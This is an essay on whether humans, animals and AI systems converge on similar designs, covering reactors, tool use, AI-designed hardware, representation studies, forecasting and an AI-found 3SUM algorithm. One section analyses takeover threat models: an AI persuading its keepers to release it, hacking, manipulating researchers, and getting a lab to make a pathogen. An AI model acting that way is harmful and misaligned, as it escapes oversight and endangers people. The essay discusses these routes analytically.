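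More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors now use light-water designs. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that their dominance was a case of lock-in. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, where a small core is a big advantage. American companies then had more experience with light water than with any other design, and government subsidies helped them sell it in Europe before the other designs had matured. Cowan thought light water might not have been the best choice for power stations, and that some engineers had good reasons to prefer gas cooling.

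Light water could also have won because it was cheaper. France had its own gas-cooled reactors and still switched to light water around 1970, largely because of cost. But by then American firms had already learned from building many light-water reactors, and nobody can now test what gas cooling would have cost after as much practice. Canada's heavy-water reactors, which have produced electricity commercially for more than half a century, are the best evidence that another design was workable.

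### Paper planes and spaghetti towers

Researchers can rerun the development of a technology in the laboratory if it is simple enough. Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, asked people to make a paper plane that flew as far as possible or to build the tallest possible tower from spaghetti and modelling clay. For each task, they set up ten separate chains of ten people. Each person spent five minutes watching and talking to earlier members of the chain, then five minutes building. The finished planes and towers stayed on display with their scores.

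The first planes flew 2.3 metres on average and the tenth flew 7.1 metres. Tower height rose from 34 cm to 53 cm. Caldwell and Millen then asked people who knew nothing about the experiment to rate the similarity of the designs from photographs, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Average similarity | Same chain | Different chains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planes | 3.34 | 3.09 |
| Towers | 3.37 | 2.72 |

So each chain developed something of its own tradition, but designs from different chains also grew more alike over time. Planes made by the last three people in each chain were more similar across chains than those made by the second to seventh people. The tenth towers resembled each other more than towers from almost any earlier position did. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, a later review, suggests that this probably happened because every chain favoured the designs that worked best.

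These effects were small. Position in the chain explained about 3% of the variation in similarity among planes and 2% among towers, and two people rating the same pair of photographs often disagreed. Performance also still varied widely between chains at the end, when the tenth planes flew an average of seven metres with a standard deviation of more than three metres.

*Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* points out that most people have probably made paper planes before. This may be why planes from unrelated chains looked more alike than towers did, though Caldwell and Millen warn that people may judge the two kinds of object by different standards.

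In *Studying Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory*, Caldwell and Millen argue that separate cultures can converge on a complex behaviour because it works, so a behaviour found in every society needn't be innate. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, chains of children also built towers. The towers didn't get taller along the chain, but those within a chain still resembled each other, so copying alone was enough to create separate traditions. Selection for what works seems to be needed to bring such traditions closer together, and ten people may be too few to show how close they would eventually get.

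### Replaying the tape

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life were rerun, the result would be radically different. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy applies this thought experiment to technology, starting with reasons to expect large differences. New technologies often combine old ones, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five components from 100. People explore these possibilities haphazardly, and whichever ones get an early lead tend to attract more effort and improve faster, as in Arthur's model.

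Clancy then gives reasons why the differences would be limited. Most combinations may be useless, in which case the number of possibilities matters much less than the number of good ones. Nature probably has a small set of universal regularities that people can discover by many routes. Human inventors can also look further across the possibilities than evolution, which has to proceed through small changes to organisms that survive.

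He concludes that path dependence is probably quite strong but that major technological paradigms will tend to appear eventually in one form or another. Accidents and policies can greatly affect the timing, order and details. He doubts that a rerun would produce technology based on principles entirely foreign to us.

The cases above fit this fairly well, since khipus, depletion gilding and etak all use familiar principles with unfamiliar mechanisms. But "eventually" can mean a very long time, as the Americas went thousands of years without a cart. Clancy's conclusion also applies only to societies in which technological improvement is already the rule, which he says is hardly a given, and it concerns human inventors. A mind that could examine far more combinations might be less likely to stay with a design adopted early by accident, but it might also find good designs that people have never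 considered.

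## Solutions found by animals and machines

Every inventor in the historical record had a human brain. Hall and Héroult may both have chosen molten cryolite because few chemical alternatives would work, but two people can also make the same choice because they find the same ideas easy to think of.

Suppose twelve designs would work equally well, but people readily think of only three of them. If two people each pick one of those three at random, they will agree a third of the time, and a historian might conclude that only about three good designs exist. If a different kind of mind readily thought of a random three of the twelve and picked one of those at random, it would agree with a human only a twelfth of the time.

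Differences among human solutions are harder to dismiss as evidence against convergence. Micronesian and Western navigators had the same kind of brain but used different methods. Minds that also differed in design would presumably arrive at different solutions at least as often, unless they searched so much more thoroughly that they all found the same best one.

A clean test of convergence would need a second general intelligence that had learned about the world without human help, and nobody has one. Animals have different brains from ours, but none has shown human-like generality. AI systems can be far more capable, but people choose their goals, parts or training data.

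### Hooks, stones and mouthfuls of water

Crows and apes both make tools and sometimes use them in the same way. New Caledonian crows poke a twig or leaf stem at a beetle larva until it bites, then pull the larva out of its hole. Chimpanzees push stems into termite mounds and pull out the soldiers that bite them. They share this method even though the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago and their brains are organized differently. A mammal's cortex is a layered sheet of neurons, while most of the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists of clusters of neurons.

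In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave two captive New Caledonian crows a straight piece of wire. In nine of ten valid trials, a female named Betty bent the wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out by its handle. Isabelle Laumer and colleagues gave five captive orangutans a similar task in 2018, and two of them made hooks from the first trial. Sarah Beck and colleagues found in 2011 that human children aged three to five consistently failed to invent the hook, though even the youngest could make one after a demonstration.

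Betty, the New Caledonian crow that bent wire into a hook, may have been less inventive than she seemed. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that 10 of 18 wild-caught crows of her species bent the plant stems they used as tools, so she may have applied an existing habit to wire. Orangutans aren't known to make hooks in the wild, so their two successes are better evidence of invention.

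These experiments are stronger evidence of task convergence than of solution convergence, because a hook is almost the only tool that works when the task is to lift a bucket by its handle from a deep tube with a single piece of wire.

There is more than one way to get food that is floating out of reach in a tube of water. In 2007 Natacha Mendes, Daniel Hanus and Josep Call tested five orangutans with a floating peanut. All five collected water from a drinking tap and spat it into the tube until the peanut rose, which took about three mouthfuls on average. Two years later, Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave four rooks, which belong to the crow family, a floating worm and a pile of stones. All four dropped stones into the tube. The apes and the birds both raised the water level, but by different means. The difference may have had little to do with their brains, since a rook can't carry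 much water in its beak and the experimenters had supplied the stones.

It's also becoming less clear how different these brains are. Martin Stacho and colleagues (2020) found that nerve fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls run in layers and columns that cross at right angles, much as they do in a mammal's cortex. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025) compared the developing brains of chickens, mice and geckos. Birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing what they sense, but the neurons in those circuits form at different times and in different regions. This suggests the two groups evolved the circuits separately.

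If so, a crow is a weaker test of whether different minds converge on the same solutions than its ancestry suggests, because its brain has come to work somewhat like an ape's. But there may be few good ways to build a brain that solves such problems, in which case even very distant minds could be less strange than expected.

*The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis*, an essay by a computer scientist, goes much further and proposes that any system with enough computing power will develop the same general kind of intelligence. Its main evidence is that primates, birds and octopuses evolved different brains but all solve complex problems, use tools and communicate, and that people often find the behaviour of crows and octopuses understandable and predictable.

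The essay describes this as a rough sketch and gives no data. People also tend to call animals intelligent when they do things people do, and researchers then test those animals on puzzles that people can understand. An animal that solves problems in a very strange way might never be included in the sample.

### Evolved antennas

Engineers can run a more controlled experiment by giving a search program a goal, some parts and a simulation of the physics, but no examples of human designs.

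In 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission with antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The program generated random ways to bend and branch a wire, simulated each one, kept the best, and made altered copies of them. After many rounds it produced an antenna that looked like a badly bent paper clip. Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and colleagues reported an efficiency of 38% for a pair of conventional spiral antennas and 93% for a pair of evolved ones. The evolved antenna followed the standard equations for currents in a wire, which the simulation used, but it didn't look like any familiar type of antenna.

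A similar search has reinvented a human design. Around 2000, William Comisky, Jessen Yu and John Koza used a program that could draw wires more or less freely to design an antenna that sent most of its signal in one direction. The program produced a row of straight parallel wires with only one connected to the power source. These are the essential features of the Yagi–Uda antenna, which two Japanese engineers invented in the 1920s and which was later installed on millions of rooftops to receive television.

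Together, the two results suggest that machines sometimes find the same solutions as humans and sometimes find different ones. Perhaps one design is much better than the rest at sending a beam in one direction with a few wires, while many shapes can cover the wide range of angles the satellites needed.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

The chips that send and receive radio signals in phones contain tiny metal structures that guide and filter the waves. Gruet (2026) notes in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* that designing them well takes years of training and months of work. Engineers usually start from a regular shape, such as a spiral or a straight line, and adjust its dimensions.

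Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, started from the desired behaviour and looked for shapes that would produce it. They trained a neural network to predict how a structure of any shape would affect radio waves, which is much faster than simulating each one. A search program could then try huge numbers of shapes and produce a design in minutes. A 16-by-16 grid in which each square is either metal or empty has 2^256 possible patterns, or about 10^77.

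The group built some of the chips, and they worked. Prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He wrote that one amplifier's layout "looked more like an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code", according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*.

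In Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'*, Toby Bi of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light describes a program that designs parts for chips that use light instead of electricity. It often finds a structure "no human would have drawn". His team built three kinds of component, up to 500 times smaller than usual. One was a mirror about 11 micrometres long that reflected up to 98.5% of the light.

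People understand the principle behind all of these devices. Waves bounce off the edges of the material and reinforce or cancel each other, as they do in a spiral. But people have no short account of what each patch is for. An engineer could test the amplifier and soon learn what it does without being able to say which part does what.

Human engineers prefer antennas made of spirals and straight lines, but a program found better shapes. The engineers' preference seems to come at least partly from human limits, because regular shapes are the ones people can draw, remember and analyse. The historical record has the same problem. Even if every radio engineer had independently chosen a spiral, their agreement could have come from these shared limits rather than from physics.

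### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as collisions between black holes. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects them by splitting a laser beam, sending it down two arms four kilometres long, and comparing the light that returns. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari asked whether a program could find better detector layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025). Just ten mirrors and beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, too many to test one by one.

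The program Urania represents every optical layout as a setting of one adjustable grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by mirrors. Making a mirror completely transparent is the same as removing it, so the program can turn one layout into another by changing numbers gradually. The smallest grid has up to 187 such numbers. Urania began with thousands of random settings, improved them in simulation, and removed parts that made no difference. It used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

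Urania found at least 50 layouts that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO. Krenn and colleagues had first optimised Voyager's own settings for each target, so any further gain had to come from the layout.

| Target | Frequency range | Largest gain in sensitivity over optimised Voyager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
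| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

A detector that is twice as sensitive can pick up events twice as far away in every direction, so it covers eight times the volume. The average gain in the last row was 4.1, which would let astronomers observe about 69 (4.1³) times as many events. These figures come from simulations that left out some practical difficulties, and nobody has built any of the detectors.

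In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari said the AI's first designs "looked like alien things" and had no sense of symmetry or beauty. He said that even after the team had tidied them up, he would have called them ridiculous if a student had proposed them. LIGO sends one laser into the point where its arms meet, but most of the layouts the team examined sent light into the arms from the side. The layout meant to detect many kinds of source used two 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager would use one 152-watt laser.

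It took the team months to work out why the designs performed so well, and they then recognised several old ideas in them. Light pushes on the mirrors in these detectors, and random variations in that push add noise. In a scheme called variational readout, the detector measures a combination of the light's properties in which most of this noise cancels. According to Quanta Magazine, Russian physicists had worked out the underlying theory decades earlier, but nobody had pursued it experimentally. The supernova design uses an optical spring, in which the pressure of light on a mirror with very little mass acts like a spring and amplifies the signal. Physicists already knew about optical springs, though Krenn and colleagues call this version a new generalisation.

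The people involved describe the designs' novelty differently. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* credits the best designs with "entirely new physics ideas". The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* reports that the researchers rediscovered many known techniques, but that many of the program's other tricks remain completely alien to them. The published analysis fits the second account better, because the designs it explains use known principles in new mechanisms.

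However, it explains only three designs in detail, all of which the researchers had simplified by hand. Simplifying the neutron-star design halved its sensitivity. People may be finding familiar principles partly because they study the designs they can understand and remove some of the parts that confuse them.

Fifty better layouts count against the idea that physics leaves few good solutions, especially since thousands of people had spent decades pushing this instrument to its limits. But 50 is tiny compared with 100 million, and most of the layouts examined share the same unusual way of feeding light into the arms, so they aren't 50 separate ideas. That agreement would be good evidence of convergence if 50 different minds had found the layouts, but one program found them all, and it sometimes reused solutions for one target as starting points for another.

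A related program designed an experiment that people have since built. Two particles are entangled if they share a single quantum state even when far apart. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to entangle two particles that had never interacted. When Mario Krenn's group used its software to search for the best way to do this, the resulting design looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. The program had found a simpler arrangement based on multiphoton interference, an effect physicists already knew from a separate area of research. A team in China reported in December 2024 that it had built the experiment and that it worked.

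In all of these searches, people supplied the parts. Urania could arrange lasers and mirrors freely, but it couldn't have designed a detector that used neither. Klimesch's *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* describes AI-based design as having biases distinct from those of human experts, which seems more accurate than calling it unbiased. The search programs also weren't general intelligences, so their results are better evidence of how many good solutions exist than of which ones another general intelligence would choose.

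### Language models as toolmakers

Language models are much more general than Urania, and their designs look much less alien.

In *VLMgineer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model that takes text and images to invent tools for a simulated robot arm. Given a picture of the scene and the code behind it, the model described several tools built from simple shapes and the movements the arm should make with each. A simulator scored the results, and the best ones went back to the model with instructions to change one feature or combine two designs.

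The 12 tasks were hard or impossible for the arm's ordinary two-fingered gripper. One of them, getting a cube out of a confined space, came from a study of New Caledonian crows. The model made a scoop to gather loose balls, and in later rounds it added walls and a guard over the top to stop the balls bouncing out. It also made a small cage to fit around a cube and drag it closer. A person who saw any of these tools would probably guess what it was for.

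The tools scored 24.3% better on average than everyday ones such as a stick, a spatula and a hockey stick, and 64.7% better than designs that three students had described in words. Neither comparison is strong evidence about the limits of human design. The everyday tools came from a set of tasks whose creators weren't trying to find the best possible tool. The students had five minutes per task, and the same AI model turned their descriptions into shapes with no later rounds of improvement.

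In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models build machines in BesiegeField, a test based on the video game Besiege. The models could use 27 kinds of part, including wheels, hinges, springs and weights. Each model wrote a program listing which part to attach where, and a simulator ran the machine. Successful vehicles often had a stable base with powered wheels. Machines for throwing boulders tended to have a pivot, a holder for the boulder and a counterweight, much like a medieval trebuchet.

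The models often described a sensible catapult but couldn't build it, attaching a part to the wrong face or pointing a wheel the wrong way.

Zhang and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, by rewarding it when its machines did well. Its best machines improved, but mostly through small changes to positions and supports. Once training had concentrated on one family of designs, the model rarely found a qualitatively different one. This looks like path dependence within a single training run, which would tend to keep a model close to the designs it started from. People who tried the same tasks after a short introduction didn't do well immediately either, but they were more willing to abandon a design and start again.

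Qwen started from human ideas. Before the reward training, it learned from 9,982 machines that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had designed, partly from descriptions collected from Besiege players. The scoring also penalised machines that rolled or carried the boulder instead of throwing it. This was reasonable in a test of throwing, but it removed some of the odder solutions that a mind unfamiliar with catapults might have found.

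### Shared training data

A language model has probably been trained on thousands of descriptions of wheels, scoops and catapults. When it designs one, it may have reached the design by working from physical constraints, or it may be repeating what people wrote, and the result would look the same. *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis* accepts this objection to its use of ChatGPT as an example and raises the question of how anyone could train a large model without a human bias.

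Researchers can look for deeper agreement by comparing the internal workings of models trained on different kinds of data. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a truer reality behind appearances.

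In their main test, Huh and colleagues took about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar. They then did the same for the captions with a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. Chance would give a match of about 1%. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, and the highest score was about 16%, or between one and two of the ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

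They also suggested what the models might be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the idea, in which the similarity between the representations of two events, a and b, reflects how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose forks appear in 10% of scenes and knives in 10%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1% of scenes. If they actually appear together in 5%, the ratio of actual to expected is 5 and its natural logarithm is about 1.6, so a good model should represent forks and knives as closely related. It could learn this from pictures or from text.

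Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) challenged the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that bigger networks tend to get higher similarity scores even when there is no real agreement. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that the items no longer corresponded and used the resulting scores as a baseline. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. The models still agreed about which items were close neighbours, but not about how far apart they were, roughly as a metro map and a street map show the same stations next to each other but at different distances.

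Other critics have narrowed the claim further. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only when similarity is measured by comparing neighbours, and that researchers disagree about what the representations supposedly converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that it's still unclear how to interpret representations that agree strongly about neighbours but weakly overall.

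*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an older problem from philosophy. If a frog snaps at both flies and small black pellets, its brain state could represent flies or anything small, dark and moving. Similarly, two models might group pictures of cows together because cows usually stand on grass. Their representations would match, but partly because both models had learned the same coincidental link between cows and grass.

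The weakened hypothesis still gives some support to convergence. A model trained on pictures and one trained on text agree more than chance predicts about which things are similar, and two minds that both group coins with screwdrivers might both think of turning a screw with a coin. But people took the pictures, wrote the captions and chose what to record, so the agreement may partly reflect their choices. Two minds could also agree completely about which things are similar and still choose different solutions.

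### Likeness between models and likeness to people

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some wrong answers may be tempting to anyone, but overlapping training data is an obvious possible cause.

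Different models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers were variations on two ideas, that time is a river and that time is a weaver.

If ten models all produce a hook as the solution, their agreement is weaker evidence of convergence than ten isolated societies each inventing the hook. The models may have drawn on the same source, like students copying from one textbook.

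Models can also agree with each other without being much like people. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann (2020) tested this with image recognition, using a measure of whether two observers make mistakes on the same pictures:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a person and a network each identify 80% of pictures correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they should agree on 68%. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that is possible. If the two actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks with quite different designs made very similar errors, while agreement between networks and people was little better than chance. In later work, networks trained on far more data came closer to people, though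 a gap remained.

In 2025, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found a similar contrast in creative tasks, including one that asks for unusual uses for everyday objects. Answers from different language models resembled each other much more than answers from different people did. How strongly minds seem to converge on uses for an object therefore depends on whether the observer has seen only language models or only people.

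The best way to separate these explanations would be to remove the human data altogether, as DeepMind has done for Go. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries. It later settled on some variations that people hadn't known. It also learned some things in an unusual order. Beginners usually learn early about ladders, a simple zigzag pattern for capturing stones, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training. A similar experiment with levers, heat and friction could have quite different results.

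## Capabilities that do not act on the physical world

Go involves only information, so friction and melting points did not shape the new variations AlphaGo Zero found. Premise 5 is that the capabilities that matter are mostly physical. But if the abilities people fear most in an AI are more like Go than like smelting aluminium, forecasters can learn little about them from the fact that there are few good ways to smelt aluminium.

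### Bostrom's six superpowers

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers", kinds of task at which an AI could outperform people by enough to gain a strategic advantage.

| Superpower | What an AI could do with it | What it acts on first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence amplification | Improve its own design | Mostly software |
| Strategizing | Pursue distant goals against intelligent opponents | Plans and rivals |
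| Social manipulation | Recruit supporters, or persuade its keepers to release it | People |
| Hacking | Take over computers or steal money | Software |
| Technology research | Design weapons, surveillance systems or spacecraft | Matter |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence and equipment | Depends on the business |

Only technology research clearly depends on making new physical things. An AI very good at strategy, manipulation or hacking could start by using existing computers, bank accounts and telephones. Gravity and chemistry wouldn't lead two such AIs to the same plan or argument.

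An AI with one of these powers could use it to get others. It could do this indirectly, using people as tools. A comment on *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that an AI could manipulate human researchers into improving it, or pay for help with money it got by hacking or running a business.

A defender of premise 5 can answer that such plans often end in physical work, like making a pathogen. If an AI persuaded a laboratory to make one, people would do the work, so it would probably look much like other laboratory work. But someone watching for unusual equipment would miss the decisive conversation in which the AI persuaded the laboratory.

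### The "normal technology" reply

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that the important property is power, not intelligence. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern people have much the same brains as people who lived before farming, but can do far more because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as another of these tools, so they compare AI with people who use AI rather than with unaided people.

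Premise 2 can also be applied in the other direction. Most of the argument about tools concerns whether an AI could match what humans do, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans with tools to match what an AI does. They accept that computers far surpass people at chess, but think few real-world tasks are like that. In many other tasks, they say, trained people are already close to the limit and the remaining error comes from chance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

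Several critics think the comparison with "humans plus AI" proves too little. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, says the claim behind it is approximately true by construction, because any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the team. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted chess contests in which a person and a computer played as a team. For years these teams beat the best computers, but according to the reply, the human had become useless by about 2013.

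This is a strong objection if the person contributes nothing. The team's power would then be the AI's, and the person would have it only while the AI cooperated. The reply's other main example partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, though. According to the reply, predictions of protein structure had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. AlphaFold beat people who had computers, but those people then started using it.

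The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the idea that human performance is near the limit. It accepts that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, but says there is no reason for that limit to be at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have put it at the level of professional pundits. Researchers later identified "superforecasters", who consistently predict better than others, and then found that teams of them with software did better still. The paper compares treating that result as the limit to seeing that the fastest person runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

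Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that doesn't depend on human skill being near a limit. In a follow-up guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they say that many limits on an AI's power are external to it, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank might require two people to approve a transfer. How well that rule works against an AI depends partly on how easily the AI could persuade or impersonate those people.

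### Forecasting as a test

Irreducible error has an exact meaning in forecasting. Suppose an event has a probability p, given everything a forecaster could know, and the forecaster says q. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

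Only the second part is the forecaster's fault. If a football team has a 60% chance of winning, the best possible average score is 0.24. Someone who says 70% will average 0.25, so a mistake of ten percentage points worsens the average by only 0.01.

This also makes good forecasters hard to rank. If two people predicted 50 such games, one always saying 60% and the other always saying 70%, the better forecaster would finish ahead only about three-quarters of the time.

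The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest between people and AIs, with about 50 questions. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and an AI built by Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that a bot won it on 5 September and that other AIs came second and fifth.

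A larger test had similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AIs were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that the results fitted parity better than a clear AI lead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AIs kept improving. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and AIs answered the same questions at the same time.

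Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds, but only barely, because AIs have caught up with top human forecasters without clearly passing them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still think AIs are worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

People and AIs seem to reach similar forecasts in quite different ways. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen says that AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, because the models lack a feel for how things tend to go. They make up for it with exhaustive research, and Preseen's AI can do in half an hour what would take the forecaster a week. For one question it read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files, and for another it followed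 Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

Developers can also rerun an AI on old questions, giving it only information from before each event, and see which instructions would have improved its forecasts. A person can't practise this way on an election whose result they already know.

This research also makes the limit harder to define, because p depends on what a forecaster could know. Someone who has read the Pope's schedule faces less irreducible error than someone who hasn't. But extra reading may not help much when events are chaotic. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather, so AIs will become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. It says this is no more reassuring about AIs' other skills than their inability to beat people at Candy Land, a children's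 game of pure luck.

A limit on forecasting ability would reassure anyone worried about an AI that could foresee every countermeasure, but it would not restrict how well an AI could prove theorems or find flaws in software.

### If all computation is physical

Another defence of premise 5 is that non-physical capabilities don't really exist. Every proof, message and cyberattack takes place in a physical system, such as a brain, a chip or a cable. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where Narayanan and Kapoor shared their essay, a reader named Justin Kollar made the related point that computation depends on power grids, water, land, minerals and labour.

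Physics does set limits here. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat,

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Today's chips use far more than that, so the practical limits come from how many chips and how much electricity someone can get. Those limits apply to every mind.

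Physical constraints do very little to make solutions alike for these capabilities. Sending "yes" takes almost exactly the same energy as sending "no", and the same chip can run two completely different proofs of a theorem. If "physical" covers everything that happens in a brain or a computer, premise 5 becomes true, but premise 3 then has to mean that physics leaves few good ways to win an argument, which the evidence about friction and molten cryolite does not support.

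Something other than physics has to narrow down the solutions to non-physical tasks. This is logic in mathematics, the code people have already written in software security, and other minds in persuasion and strategy.

### Mathematics

Logic determines which statements are true, but there are usually many ways to prove them. Elisha Loomis's *The Pythagorean Proposition* collects more than 300 proofs of Pythagoras' theorem. Minsky's reasons for expecting aliens to share our arithmetic apply to very simple ideas, and long proofs can vary much more.

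A result from October 2026 allows an unusually close comparison between an AI's method and what people had tried. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and researchers had tried for decades to lower the exponent without success. Many assumed it could not be lowered, and used this assumption to argue that other problems were hard too.

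Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, disproved the conjecture that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, requires about n² steps. Their method takes about n^1.9992. They also reduced the time needed to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from about n³ to n^2.9995. Claude discovered the central algorithm and later checked the main results in Lean, a system for verifying proofs by computer.

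In practice the saving is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, n² is only about 1% bigger than n^1.9992, and the new method also has enormous constant factors. Even without them, it would not be twice as fast until the list reached about 10^376 numbers. The result matters because it shows that n² is not the minimum.

Claude found this algorithm while working on a different task. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic designs that relied on a related problem being hard. The model wrote 16 million tokens with no human input and found a faster way to solve that problem instead.

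Claude's algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer are needed. Computing each of those entries separately repeats a lot of work, and computing the whole answer wastes work on entries that aren't needed. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a recursive method for multiplying such tables, based on an identity by Arnold Schönhage. Claude's algorithm follows only the branches of that recursion that lead to the needed entries.

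Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, give a version of the identity that shows where the saving comes from. To find p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then, for any values of the x's and y's,

Σⱼ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

where j runs from 1 to 3. Suppose p₁ = 2, p₂ = 3, q₁ = 4 and q₂ = 5, so the answer should be 8 + 15 = 23. If every x and y is 1, the three brackets come to 14, 22 and −7, which add up to 29. Subtracting 2 × 3 leaves 23.

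This uses seven multiplications instead of two, but the x's and y's can be anything, and a clever choice lets many entries of the answer share the six multiplications inside the brackets. If each shared multiplication serves 81 entries and every entry is wanted, each entry needs one multiplication of its own plus 6/81 of a shared one, or about 1.07 in total. Applying the trick ten times in a row reduces the multiplications per entry from 1,024 to about two. The preparation takes so much work, however, that the trick saves effort only when the tables are extremely long.

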